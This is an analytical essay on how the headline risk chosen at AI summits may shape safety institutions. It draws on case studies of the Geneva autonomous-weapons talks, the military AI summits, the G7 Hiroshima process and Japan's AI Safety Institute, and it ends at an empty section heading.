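# How the choice of headline risk in AI diplomacy shapes which safety institutions get built

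## How a headline risk could shape an institution

Governments have held international summits on artificial intelligence (AI) at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, Seoul in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in 2026. Separate talks cover military AI. These meetings usually end with a communiqué, an agreed statement that is rarely legally binding. The hosts or the texts usually present one danger as the main reason for meeting, and this is the meeting's headline risk. Over the same years, several governments set up safety institutes, which are public bodies that test advanced AI systems and research their risks. The early history of these institutes suggests that the headline risk alone doesn't determine what they do.

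*The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) lists 27 invited countries and the European Union as signatories of the Bletchley Declaration. The United Kingdom, as host, brings the total to 29. Nearly a year after the declaration, *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) counted only seven signatories with a safety institute or similar body. Formally, the seven bodies had little in common. The table combines that survey with a comparison of the same bodies by a think tank, the Centre for Future Generations, in *The global AI safety institute network, explained* (2024). All figures are from 2024.

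| Body | Main tasks | Known funding |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Safety Institute | Evaluations, research, international coordination | £100 million at first, with yearly funding to continue until 2030 |
| US AI Safety Institute | Evaluations, standards | $10 million for 2024/25 |
| Japan AI Safety Institute | Evaluation methods, standards | Unclear |
| EU AI Office | Regulation, codes of practice, evaluations | €46.5 million to start |
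| Singapore Digital Trust Centre | Research, testing | S$50 million in 2022 |
| Canada AI Safety Institute | Evaluations | C$50 million over five years |
| France AI Evaluation Center | Research and innovation, evaluations | Unclear |

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do, tends to do or can be made to do. Nearly all the bodies planned evaluations, but their roles differed. Japan's ruled out doing its own research and development, while the EU AI Office enforces a law and can punish companies that break it. In Seoul, ten countries and the EU agreed to link their institutes in a network to promote "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI. The Centre for Future Generations observed that what that meant for each institute was "very much up to the interpretation of each". *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) similarly argues that coordination through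 the summits has produced no single model, and that mandates and budgets determine whether a government can carry out its commitments.

Critics instead find the institutes too similar. According to *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026), they watch only frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, and have no mandate to examine systems already in use. This is overstated, since the Centre for Future Generations listed tests after release among the tasks of both the British and the American institutes, and the EU AI Office regulates the whole European market. The complaint still matters, because a headline risk might explain what the institutes share, including what they neglect, but very little about how they differ.

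### The four risks

Four dangers have competed for first place.

Misinformation is any false information, and disinformation is misinformation spread to deceive. AI makes it cheap to produce synthetic content (text, images, sound or video that a machine has made or altered). The harm depends on whether people see the material and believe it, so the relevant experts are engineers who can trace where a picture or recording came from, and media researchers.

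Once activated, autonomous weapons select and attack targets without further human action. Much of the argument about them is over the legal questions of whether a commander can use such a weapon within the laws of war and who is responsible for a mistake. An institution focused on these weapons would therefore need disarmament lawyers and military officers.

Biological misuse means using AI to help make or spread a dangerous pathogen or toxin. It is one kind of misuse, which covers any harm that someone deliberately uses an AI system to cause. A tester has to know which answers would really help an attacker, and governments keep some of that knowledge secret. *AI Safety Institutes* (Variengien and Martinet, 2024) points out that only authorised government bodies may be able to run certain tests that touch on national security. Testing for biological misuse therefore creates a demand for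 biologists with security clearance.

Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. It can happen without anyone intending harm. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) traces the worry to debates in the mid-2000s about hypothetical machines far more capable than people, and to later work on "accidents", such as harmful side effects. Most of the people who can study the problem are machine-learning researchers, because they know how developers train these systems and where the training goes wrong.

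The boundaries between risks are loose, and so is the idea of a headline risk. A single passage of the Bletchley Declaration names misuse and problems of control, highlights cybersecurity and biotechnology, and adds disinformation as a risk that frontier AI may amplify. Order and emphasis make one of them the headline. Some of the risks also share tools. A team that evaluates models for dangerous autonomy can use much of the same equipment and many of the same staff to evaluate them for biological knowledge, though it will need biologists to write the questions. Very little of that equipment or staff expertise would help it draft a treaty on weapons.

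### From headline to institution

The argument that a headline risk shapes institutions has several steps, starting with the summit host. In the short history of the AI summits, the host has usually drawn up the guest list, and, according to Velasco and colleagues, the main focus has largely followed the host's national priorities.

The choice of risk then affects who attends. A meeting about pathogens needs health and security ministries, while one about autonomous weapons needs defence ministries and diplomats. Velasco and colleagues warned that adding general questions of misinformation and manipulated content would draw in a much larger group of technology companies and bring existing disputes over social media into the talks. Writing before the Paris summit, they noted that its French organisers had added tracks on work and culture and expected more than 90 countries. The desired guest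 list could also influence the choice of risk, since a host who wants many participants has good reason to pick a broad theme.

Next, some of the summit's guests write its communiqué, while others only attend. At Bletchley, all 28 invited participants sent ministers, but a smaller group of leaders met the next day and agreed a further statement on safety testing. If the chain holds, the specialists among the drafters put their own subject and remedies into the text.

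The text then has to become a mandate, which sets out what an institution is told or allowed to work on and with what powers. Governments write mandates into a founding document, such as a policy paper, order, decision or law. This looks like the weakest link in the chain, because officials at home can ignore a communiqué or repeat its words but mean something else by them. In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Guo and Zhang (2026) measured which words cluster around "safety" in official texts from 2023 to 2025. The closest word was "health" in EU documents, "robustness" in American ones and "stability" in Chinese ones. They conclude that each government responds to a shared alarm through its own administrative habits, which are product law in the EU, risk management in the US and social order in China. The comparison is a little unfair, because a product-safety law will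 refer to health whatever its drafters fear from AI. Still, their account is the most serious rival to the chain, since it implies that summits supply only the vocabulary and domestic bureaucracies determine the rest.

Finally, the headline risk could shape an institution's budget and staff. A director whose mandate includes biological misuse can ask the treasury for secure laboratories and advertise for biologists, while one whose mandate includes standards will hire people who know how to write them.

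### Framing, agenda-setting and path dependence

Political science and communication research have names for the mechanisms that would make such a chain work. One is issue framing, which concerns how people understand a problem. Entman (1993), in *Framing*, defined it as selecting some aspects of reality and making them more salient in a text, so as to promote a particular definition of the problem, its cause, its moral meaning or its remedy. He describes an experiment by Kahneman and Tversky about a disease expected to kill 600 people. 72 per cent of subjects chose the programme with a certain outcome when they were told it would save 200 people, but only 22 per cent chose it when they were told 400 would die. A summit can likewise present the danger from an AI model as loss of control, where the model is the cause and the remedy is better training and testing, or as misuse, where a person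 is the cause and the remedy is to limit what the model will tell them. Entman cautioned, however, that finding a frame in a text does not guarantee that it influenced the audience, so a communiqué that puts one risk first may not have swayed the officials who read it.

Agenda-setting is about which problems get attention. McCombs and Shaw argued in the original study, *The agenda-setting function of mass media* (1972), that readers judge how important an issue is from how much news there is about it and where editors place it. A story that stays on the front page all week seems more important than one on page twelve, even to a reader who disagrees with it. A host who gives ministers two days on one danger likewise makes that danger seem more important.

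Path dependence would explain why an early choice lasts. Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, found that some scholars used the term broadly, to mean only that earlier events affect later ones. He preferred a narrower sense, in which each step in one direction makes another more likely because switching keeps getting harder. The familiar example is the QWERTY keyboard. Typists learned the layout manufacturers sold, which gave manufacturers a reason to keep selling it, though critics dispute that QWERTY beat a better layout.

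Pierson's clearer illustration is an urn that holds one red ball and one black. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. If the first ball is red, the chance of drawing red next rises from 50 to about 67 per cent. Once the urn holds fifty of each, drawing a red ball raises the chance only from 50 to about 50.5 per cent. The early draws, which are largely luck, therefore have the most influence on the urn's eventual mix of colours.

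New institutions have several of the features that produce this pattern. They are expensive to start, their staff become skilled at the work they do first, and they benefit from matching their work to that of partner bodies. An institute that has spent two years building tests for one danger will therefore find it cheaper to keep testing for that danger, even if ministers are no longer focused on it.

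### What the record should show

If a headline risk shapes an institution in this way, four things should be visible in each case: the founding document repeats wording from the communiqué, funding goes to the work that wording describes, the institution's hires and partners suit that work, and the institution changes when the headline risk changes.

Shared wording is the easiest sign of influence to check and also to misread. "Safe" and "trustworthy" appear in almost every official text on AI, so a match on those words is not evidence of influence. A specific match, such as a named threat or a particular kind of test, is better evidence if the institution's powers also fit the phrase.

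Spending is better evidence, because a government cannot spend the same money on two things. Its timing and source also matter. Singapore's S$50 million dates from 2022, before any AI summit, and the EU AI Office's first budget came out of existing funds. It is also hard to infer priorities from a total without knowing what the institution bought with it.

An institution's staff and partners show how it interprets its mandate. A body that talks about pathogens but employs no biologists, and works with no laboratory that does, has adopted the headline risk largely in name. Staffing is weaker evidence for small institutes, which may borrow experts from another agency or fail to hire them because AI companies pay more.

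Change over time is the most ambiguous evidence. *Position* (2026), a paper on the limits of behavioural testing, lists the summits' move from "Safety" to "Action" to "Impact" alongside the renaming of the British and American institutes, but adds that each shift "has an independent cause". A name can also change without the work changing. The UK government announced that the international network of institutes had dropped "safety" from its title, but members were still discussing the science of evaluation when they met in Seoul in 2026, according to Britain's AI Security Institute (2026). If an institution stays the same while the headline changes, the headline may never have mattered, or the first headline may have mattered so much that path dependence now protects the institution's work from the second. Only the earlier evidence on wording, money and staff can distinguish between these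 explanations.

Even a case with all four signs could mislead, because the institution may be older than the summit. Britain announced the taskforce that became its institute in April 2023, seven months before Bletchley. If the people who run such a body also help prepare the summit, the institution's expertise may shape the choice of headline, rather than the reverse. Baumgartner and Jones, in *Positive and Negative Feedback in Politics*, fault political scientists for treating institutions only as causes of policy, when shifts in how people understand an issue also lead governments to redesign them. The same body can be a cause and an effect in different years. Knowing when the host settled on a theme, which can be months before the communiqué, helps show which came first. What governments later added to an older body is also useful evidence. The original plan for the European Commission's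 AI Office was about enforcing the EU's AI law, and the Commission gave it the duties of a safety institute only when the network was formed.

The other difficulty is that one government may host the summit, lead the drafting and then write the institute's founding document. Similar wording is then to be expected, because the same officials had the same worry both times, and the institute might have looked identical without any summit. Countries that signed but did not host provide better evidence, though a match there also has more than one explanation. Araujo and colleagues judge that the British process leading up to Bletchley heavily influenced the American and Japanese institutes, but a government can copy another country's institute without caring which risk headlined that country's summit.

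## Autonomous weapons: the Geneva talks and the military AI summits

Governments have been discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, nine years before the Bletchley summit. They have produced a good deal of draft law but no shared body that can test a weapon. This fits the idea that a headline risk shapes institutions, since a worry about weapons went to disarmament diplomats, who wrote texts. But it is weaker evidence than it first appears, given what else could have happened.

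The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or strike soldiers and civilians alike. States can add protocols to the convention, each on one kind of weapon. The five so far cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and, most recently in 2003, explosives left behind after a war. Supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons often cite the 1995 laser protocol, because states agreed to it before armies were widely using such lasers.

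States could have dealt with autonomous weapons outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, raised them in a 2013 report to the Human Rights Council, where the issue was the right to life. The CCW's parties took up the subject later that year, and since then most of the argument has been about the laws of war.

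The parties decide by consensus, so in practice any one of the 128 can block a decision by objecting. The same rule binds the experts who prepare the texts. Their working draft opens with a reminder that nothing has reached consensus until everything has, so a delegation can accept a paragraph in March and still block it in September.

### How the mandate changed

According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, a history of the process, states began with informal expert meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016 to "discuss the questions" that the technology raised. In 2016 the convention's Fifth Review Conference set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). The name is a little misleading, because the group is open to every party and consists mostly of national delegations, not scientists chosen for their expertise. Its first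 session, due in August 2017, did not take place because too many parties had not paid their dues. In 2019 the group agreed on eleven guiding principles, including that humanitarian law applies to these weapons and that people remain responsible for using them.

The parties have rewritten the group's mandate several times, and have fought over very few words. In December 2021, the Sixth Review Conference told the group to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (GGE on LAWS, 2022). In November 2023, the parties moved closer to a treaty by telling it to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (reprinted in CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties, *Final report*, 2025). The group was to meet for ten days a year, draw on legal, military and technological expertise, and report to the Seventh Review Conference in November 2026,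 though the parties hoped it would finish by the end of 2025.

A briefing in the Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62* calls this "a carefully crafted formula". An "instrument" might be a binding protocol or a set of voluntary guidelines, so states that wanted a treaty and states that wanted none could work on the same paragraphs, as long as they left the purpose of those paragraphs open.

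The Netherlands chaired the group from 2024 and guided its talks with a "rolling text", a draft that the chair revised as the sessions went on. In the December version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), even the definition of an autonomous weapon was only provisionally agreed, and the opening phrase that tied it to the convention was still in square brackets, which mark disputed wording.

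Support for moving on to negotiations grew quickly. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that Brazil spoke for 42 countries in September 2025 when it called the rolling text a sufficient basis for negotiations. By August 2026, the number of states in support had passed 70, including 66 parties to the convention, according to the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026). The counts come from people who want a treaty, but they rest on public statements and are easy to check. Because the convention works by consensus, any one party can block negotiations, so the support of 66 of its 128 parties is not enough.

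The group finished its work. According to a UN transcript, its chair told the conference's preparatory committee that the experts had adopted their report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The official presiding over that meeting praised the agreed elements as an important basis for what came next.

### The Seventh Review Conference

Before the conference, the Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer, who was to chair the relevant committee, circulated a draft mandate. The mandate provided for fifteen days of negotiation in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) wanted a faster schedule of twenty-five days of talks and a draft in 2027.

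The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 and overran into the early hours of Saturday 21 November. The fullest account of the last night is *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), published in the newsletter of Lex International, an organisation that attends these meetings. Løvold plainly wants a treaty. Early in the week, a clear majority backed the plan for a binding protocol. By Thursday evening, all its operative parts were in square brackets. On Friday the "protocol" became a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to define, then a protocol again, then an instrument "with the presumption of a protocol", and finally an instrument with binding and non-binding elements.

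At about two in the morning, the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that would include prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both the word "negotiate" and the prohibitions. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the prohibitions were gone. Løvold's headline blames both Russia and the United States, and both had worked to weaken earlier drafts. But in Løvold's account of the last exchange, only Russia refuses, so it is unclear whether the United States would have accepted "negotiate".

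The parties finally adopted a two-year mandate. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the group is to draft an international instrument in 2027 and 2028, and that states will decide only when the drafting ends whether it becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The United States had argued for voluntary norms, and Russia held that existing humanitarian law already covers these weapons. Most other governments replied that the drafters of those laws did not have automated targeting in mind.

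Switzerland, which presided, called the result a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules, and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, called the agreement empty. That seems too harsh, because the experts previously had a mandate to formulate elements of an instrument and now have one to write the instrument, with an end date. But the new mandate uses the same verb as in 2021, and any party can still block the result in 2028.

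### Votes in New York

The UN General Assembly decides by majority, so its votes show how the talks might look without the consensus rule. It cannot bind states on such matters or change the mandate of a body under another treaty. It has adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. The 2026 figures are from the vote in its First Committee, which handles disarmament.

| Vote | For | Against | Abstaining | States voting against |
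|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution 78/241, December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | Belarus, India, Mali, Russia |
| Resolution 79/62, December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| Resolution 80/57, December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| First Committee, October 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

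The resolutions requested more over time, while their vote totals stayed much the same. The first requested a survey of governments' views, which the UN Secretary-General published as *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024). The second set up two days of informal consultations in New York, open to states outside the CCW. The third urged the Geneva group to complete its elements with a view to future negotiations. The 2026 text, as Løvold quotes it, called on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument", which the CCW declined to do three weeks later.

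The United States voted for the resolution in 2023 and against it in 2025 and 2026. In between, the administration in Washington changed, and with it the American attitude to new international rules. The headline risk stayed the same, and the weapons had not become less worrying. Any explanation of the Geneva result based on the choice of headline risk has to account for the change in administration.

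### The summits on responsible military AI

The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, known as REAIM, began in 2023 as a way around this deadlock. They are separate from the Bletchley series, although both series held a summit in Seoul in 2024. They also cover much more than weapons that choose their own targets, including software that recommends targets to a human officer, plans supply routes or sorts intelligence. Each state chooses whether to endorse the final text, so no country can veto it for the others.

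The Netherlands and South Korea co-hosted the first summit in The Hague in February 2023. Its Call to Action invited states to draw up national strategies and principles for military AI, and stated that people remain responsible and accountable for decisions when they use it. The Blueprint for Action, from the Seoul summit in September 2024, was more specific. It covered risk assessment, legal review and human involvement, and called for human control over every action critical to a decision to use nuclear weapons. The American and Chinese presidents affirmed that idea between themselves two months later. The third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, produced 20 principles, including clear chains of command, thorough testing, and training for the people who operate the systems. The principles also encouraged states to tell one another how they oversee military AI, where national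 security allows.

The United States launched its own text, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, at the Hague summit and issued a revised version in November 2023. It is the most technical of the four. States that endorse it agree to have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses, give each system a well-defined purpose, test it for that purpose throughout its life, and keep the ability to switch it off if it behaves in unintended ways.

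| Text | Date | States endorsing | Large powers outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM Call to Action, The Hague | February 2023 | About 60 | Russia, India |
| US-led Political Declaration | Revised November 2023 | Nearly 60 by late 2024 | China, Russia, India |
| REAIM Blueprint for Action, Seoul | September 2024 | 61 at the summit | China, Russia, India |
| REAIM principles, A Coruña | February 2026 | 35 of the 85 attending | United States, China, Russia |

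China endorsed the Hague text but neither of its successors, while the United States endorsed the first two texts but not the third. No country can veto an opt-in process, but countries can decline to join, and the loss is worst among those with the most advanced military AI. Still, the 35 countries that endorsed the A Coruña text included Britain, France, Germany and South Korea, which have serious armed forces and, in most cases, AI expertise in government. If they had wanted a joint testing body, the countries that stayed out could not have stopped them from building one.

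The summits created one institution. The Dutch government announced at The Hague that it would set up a Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, and a think tank, the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, ran its secretariat. The commission brought together former officials, scholars and technical specialists, and was chaired by Yun Byung-se, a former South Korean foreign minister. Its main report, *Responsible by Design*, published in September 2025, argues that armed forces should build legal and ethical limits into a system from the start of its design. The commission could advise on how to do this but had no power to inspect systems to check whether armed forces had done it.

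### Staff, money and tests

Every version of the Geneva group's mandate since 2016 has contained the words "emerging technologies in the area of lethal autonomous weapon systems". This match with the group's headline is weak evidence that the headline shaped the mandate, because the same parties choose the subject and write the mandate, often in the same document. The match between the Hague summit and the commission is better evidence, since the commission would probably not exist without the summit. But a similar problem remains, because the Dutch government both hosted the summit and founded the commission.

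The CCW's spending is small. The UN's *Estimated Costs 2026 Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2025) puts the group's ten days of meetings at $325,400. Fifteen days would have cost $442,700 and twenty $560,000, so each extra day adds about $23,500. The UN's *Estimated Costs Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* (2025) gives $299,100 for the conference and $620,900 for the convention's permanent staff, and the UN (2025) estimated another $99,400 for the preparatory committee. These add up to about $1.34 million for 2026, nearly half of it for salaries, excluding the meetings on older protocols.

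The convention's permanent staff fill two posts, which make up its support unit. The CCW Implementation Support Unit's yearly report, *Rapport de l'Unité d'appui à l'application* (2025), describes its routine work. The unit registers delegates, prepares agendas and working papers, advises the chair on procedure, maintains the website and writes to governments that have not paid. In 2025 it supported two sessions of the expert group and four informal consultations between them. It billed the parties $1.36 million for the year, about a seventh of what the US AI Safety Institute had for 2024/25. By the end of August they had paid 91.4 per cent, leaving $117,469 outstanding, plus $169,049 from earlier years.

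These totals leave out the largest cost, the salaries of the diplomats, lawyers and officers whom governments send, but those people, too, are there to negotiate. The organisations listed as attending the 2025 CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties fit the pattern. They were the Red Cross, a demining centre, the UN's disarmament research institute, campaigners and a few universities, with no AI company or testing laboratory. A single attendance list is limited evidence, particularly for this meeting. No regional group could find a chair for it, so the parties cut it from three days to one, and Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* timed it at 31 minutes.

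None of these bodies can test a system. The Geneva group has no laboratory, no engineers of its own and no right of access to weapons. The summits have no permanent staff, and the Political Declaration leaves testing to the state that owns the system. The case fits the theory well on money and staff, because the headline was about weapons and law, and governments paid for meetings and sent lawyers.

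The headline risk also widened in 2023, from autonomous weapons to military AI in general, but the Geneva group kept its name and subject, and governments opened a new track instead. In December 2024 the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/239 on AI in the military domain by 159 votes to 2. The Netherlands and South Korea, which hosted the first two summits, had proposed it. The group's unchanged subject is roughly what one would expect from path dependence. Each new mandate cites the decisions behind the last one, and after a decade of work on one definition and one set of draft elements, few delegations would want to start again on a broader subject that includes logistics software. The UN's new scientific panel on AI could not take up the broader subject either, because its scope is non-military.

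### Why there is no testing body

One explanation is that making weapons the headline risk leads to law because arms control works that way. States already have a treaty designed to produce protocols, so they treat a new weapon as a possible subject for another one. They then need people who can define "select a target" precisely. Measurement comes later, if at all, because inspectors need a rule to inspect against. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has inspectors and a network of laboratories, but it began work only when the chemical weapons treaty came into force in 1997. If this explanation is right, the Geneva talks may simply be at an early stage.

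Arms control has not always followed that order. In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up a Group of Scientific Experts to study how seismic stations could detect underground nuclear explosions. The group ran large international trials of the method from 1984, and governments did not agree a ban on nuclear tests until 1996. It was a technical body with an arms-control headline, and it was set up during the Cold War in a forum that worked by consensus. So neither the headline nor the consensus rule can fully explain what is missing now.

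The other explanation is that secrecy and consensus would have blocked a technical body whichever risk was the headline. A delegation that spent a night removing the word "negotiate" would probably not have let foreign engineers examine its drones. Secrecy also explains why the seismologists could do what AI testers can't. A seismic station can detect an explosion in another country without anyone's permission. A weapon's autonomy is in its software, so a drone that picks its own target may look exactly like one with a distant pilot, and an update can turn one into the other overnight. Testers therefore need permission to examine the weapon itself.

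Secrecy looks like the more important of the two obstacles, because the REAIM summits removed the other one and the result was the same. The Political Declaration is especially good evidence that wording alone does not produce a technical institution. It calls for testing across a system's whole life and for a way to switch it off, which is close to what a safety institute might ask of a company, yet each government kept responsibility for that work.

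Governments already had military institutions that could assess autonomous weapons when the Geneva talks began. Armed forces had test ranges, and many had lawyers to review new weapons, as a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires of the states that have joined it. In 2012, two years before the first expert meeting in Geneva, the Pentagon issued a directive requiring realistic testing of autonomous weapons before soldiers receive them. Governments had no comparable institutions for commercial chatbots in 2023, when they began to found safety institutes. Military institutions could not make rules that bound other countries, so governments needed diplomacy for that.

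The choice of headline risk therefore had a real but limited effect. It took the subject to a forum whose experts write law, and that forum's approach has hardly changed since. The lack of a shared testing body probably has a different cause, which is that the governments that own these weapons did not want one.

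## Disinformation and synthetic content: the G7 process and the network of institutes

Disinformation became a headline risk in 2023, when the Group of Seven (G7) began talks on generative AI, which produces text, images and sound. The G7 consists of seven large democracies (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States), and the EU joins its meetings. The talks led to a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers and a questionnaire about how they follow it. Several G7 governments were also about to set up safety institutes that could work on technical problems, an option the diplomats in Geneva lacked. Japan led the talks, but the first list of tasks for its own institute did not include disinformation.

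### The survey of G7 governments

When the G7's digital ministers met in April 2023, under Japan's chairmanship, they agreed to act together against disinformation. They also considered a call to evaluate AI models under common standards, but Asia News Network (2023) reported that the final declaration left it out and that members had shown different attitudes to AI. The G7 had therefore considered and dropped shared testing before anyone ranked the risks.

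In May 2023 the G7's leaders met in Hiroshima and told ministers to set up the Hiroshima AI Process, a working group on generative AI. Gulf Today's *G7 calls for responsible use of generative artificial intelligence* (2023) quotes the five topics they suggested. Foreign information manipulation, "including disinformation", was fourth, after governance, intellectual property and transparency.

Disinformation moved to first place because of a survey that Japan sent to G7 members in June. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, analysed the replies. Every respondent named disinformation and the manipulation of opinion as a risk of generative AI, and most named breaches of intellectual property and threats to privacy, according to 上河辺 (2023), in *AI に関する国際的なルールメイキングと生成 AI のインパクト*, an article for a Japanese foundation. In testimony published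 by openparliament.ca, Canada's privacy commissioner gave a longer list, in the order of disinformation, copyright, privacy, then bias and discrimination.

This ranking is weaker evidence of alarm than it looks. It seems to reflect how many governments named each risk, so a risk that all of them thought moderately serious could rank above one that a few thought catastrophic. There were also very few respondents, and their leaders had suggested disinformation as a topic only a month earlier. OECD's *G7 Hiroshima Process on Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)* itself calls the results "a snapshot in time".

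### From the survey to the code of conduct

The ministers considered the results in an online meeting on 7 September 2023, which lasted one hour according to *Ｇ７広島AIプロセス 閣僚級会合の概要* (Cabinet Office of Japan, 2023). Their statement (G7, 2023) lists disinformation second among their shared concerns, after transparency, but omits the ranking. It also outlines ten possible principles for developers, including the use of watermarks or similar techniques so that people can identify AI-generated content. The ministers planned joint projects with international organisations, such as research on recognising disinformation made with AI, but did not name a budget for these projects or a body to run them.

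Disinformation remained the headline risk in public. Japan's prime minister, Fumio Kishida, warned a UN-sponsored conference in Kyoto that October that elaborate fake images could cause social disorder. When ministers agreed the final package in December, the Yomiuri newspaper attributed the agreement to their shared urgency about false information, as elections were due in Taiwan, the EU and the United States and fake videos from Gaza were circulating. That report, carried as Asia News Network's *G7 agrees on AI-related guidelines at ministerial meeting* (2023), also recommends Originator Profile, a Japanese technology that lets readers check who published something online. The Yomiuri helps to develop it, so the newspaper had its own reasons to stress the problem.

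The text the leaders approved in October 2023, the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, has a different emphasis. It contains eleven voluntary actions, the first of which is to test systems for seven kinds of risk. The list starts with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, followed by hacking, dangers to health and safety, models that copy themselves, and bias. Disinformation appears sixth, as one example of a threat to democratic values. The last item is a chain reaction that could harm a whole city or community. The headline of one news report, Information Age's *G7 warns of AI self-replication risk*, came from the fourth item.

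The order of the risks in the G7 code probably comes from the voluntary commitments that the White House obtained from seven AI companies in July 2023. Those commitments list weapons, hacking, the use of tools, self-replication and bias in the same sequence and in very similar words. The G7's drafters seem to have started with this American list and added the threats to democratic values, the risk that every government had named in the survey.

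The seventh action reflects the concern about disinformation more specifically. It calls for developers to build ways of authenticating content and recording its provenance, meaning where it came from. The record should identify the model or service that made the content but need not identify the user. The American commitments contain the same provision, including the exemption for users, so the survey can't have been its source, even though the shared wording seems to link the provision to the headline risk. The survey may still have helped to keep it in the code.

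### The reporting framework

Under Italy's 2024 presidency, the G7 asked the OECD to find ways of monitoring whether organisations apply the International Code of Conduct, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). The OECD's pilot *Reporting Framework for the International Code of Conduct* (2024) reprints the code's call for research on disinformation above questions about how each organisation identifies and classifies risks.

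The full framework opened in February 2025. It has 39 questions in seven sections, the fifth of which covers labels, watermarks and provenance. Organisations assess themselves, and the OECD publishes their answers. By 1 May 2026, 25 had reported, according to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *広島AIプロセス「報告枠組み」参加に向けた手引き* (2026). Nine were Japanese and seven were American, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon. The others included a South Korean preparatory school. Meta had not reported. Later in May, the OECD released a second version with multiple-choice answers to attract smaller organisations, and 57 organisations said they would take part.

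The process has also gained supporters outside the G7. Kishida presented a wider framework for cooperation at the OECD in May 2024 and again chose disinformation as the example of AI's "dark side". GZERO Media's *Japan confronts the dark side of AI* (2024) describes the speech and found the framework short on detail. A group of friendly countries has since formed around the process, and the group adopted an action plan in Tokyo in March 2026, according to CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process*. CAIDP, an AI policy campaign group, itself belongs to the process's partner community.

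More signatories and easier forms may well make companies more open, but companies still face no test that would expose exaggerated claims about how well their watermarks work.

### Japan's institute

Kishida announced a Japanese safety institute in December 2023, the same month the G7 completed the Hiroshima package. His stated reason, quoted in Digital Watch's *Japan to Establish AI Safety Institute in January 2024*, was that international awareness of AI safety had grown and that Japan needed an organisation to research evaluation methods and create standards.

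The institute opened on 14 February 2024. *Launch of AI Safety Institute* (2024), the launch notice from the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), lists three provisional tasks: to study criteria and standards for safety evaluation, to examine evaluation methods, and to work with similar institutes abroad, specifically the American and British ones. The notice does not mention disinformation, watermarks or the Hiroshima code, although Japan had spent most of the previous year on them.

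Japan's AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) traces its origins to both the G7 process and the Bletchley summit. A timeline in its *AI Safety Institute (AISI)* (2024) runs from the G7's code in October 2023 through the Bletchley summit in November to the institute's founding, and a later presentation by J-AISI (2025) also describes the institute as "following" both. The timeline doesn't show which mattered more. The wording of the institute's tasks and its choice of partners suggest that Bletchley did, which agrees with the view of Araujo and colleagues that the British process heavily influenced Japan's design.

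Disinformation came back in September 2024, when the institute published a guide to what companies should check in evaluating an AI system. Preventing misinformation, disinformation and manipulation is one of the guide's ten headings, alongside privacy, fairness and security. This is a modest place for the danger that had topped the survey, but it shows that a technical institute can work on disinformation.

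The division of labour between ministries probably explains much of the gap. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, which oversees broadcasting and telecoms, ran the Hiroshima talks. The institute was set up within the Information-technology Promotion Agency, which belongs to the economy ministry and works on computer security and digital skills. Nine ministries and offices take part in the institute, including the communications ministry, so disinformation experts were not excluded. But that ministry had its own means of dealing with disinformation. Since April 2025, for example, a law it administers has required large platforms to respond faster to requests to remove harmful posts.

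Funding and staffing are less useful evidence of which risk shaped the institute. According to *National approaches to AI safety diverge in focus*, a comparison by the financial think tank OMFIF, the institute's early funding is unclear, and its first director, Akiko Murakami, had been chief digital officer of an insurance company. Her appointment does not suggest a focus on any one danger.

### The network of institutes

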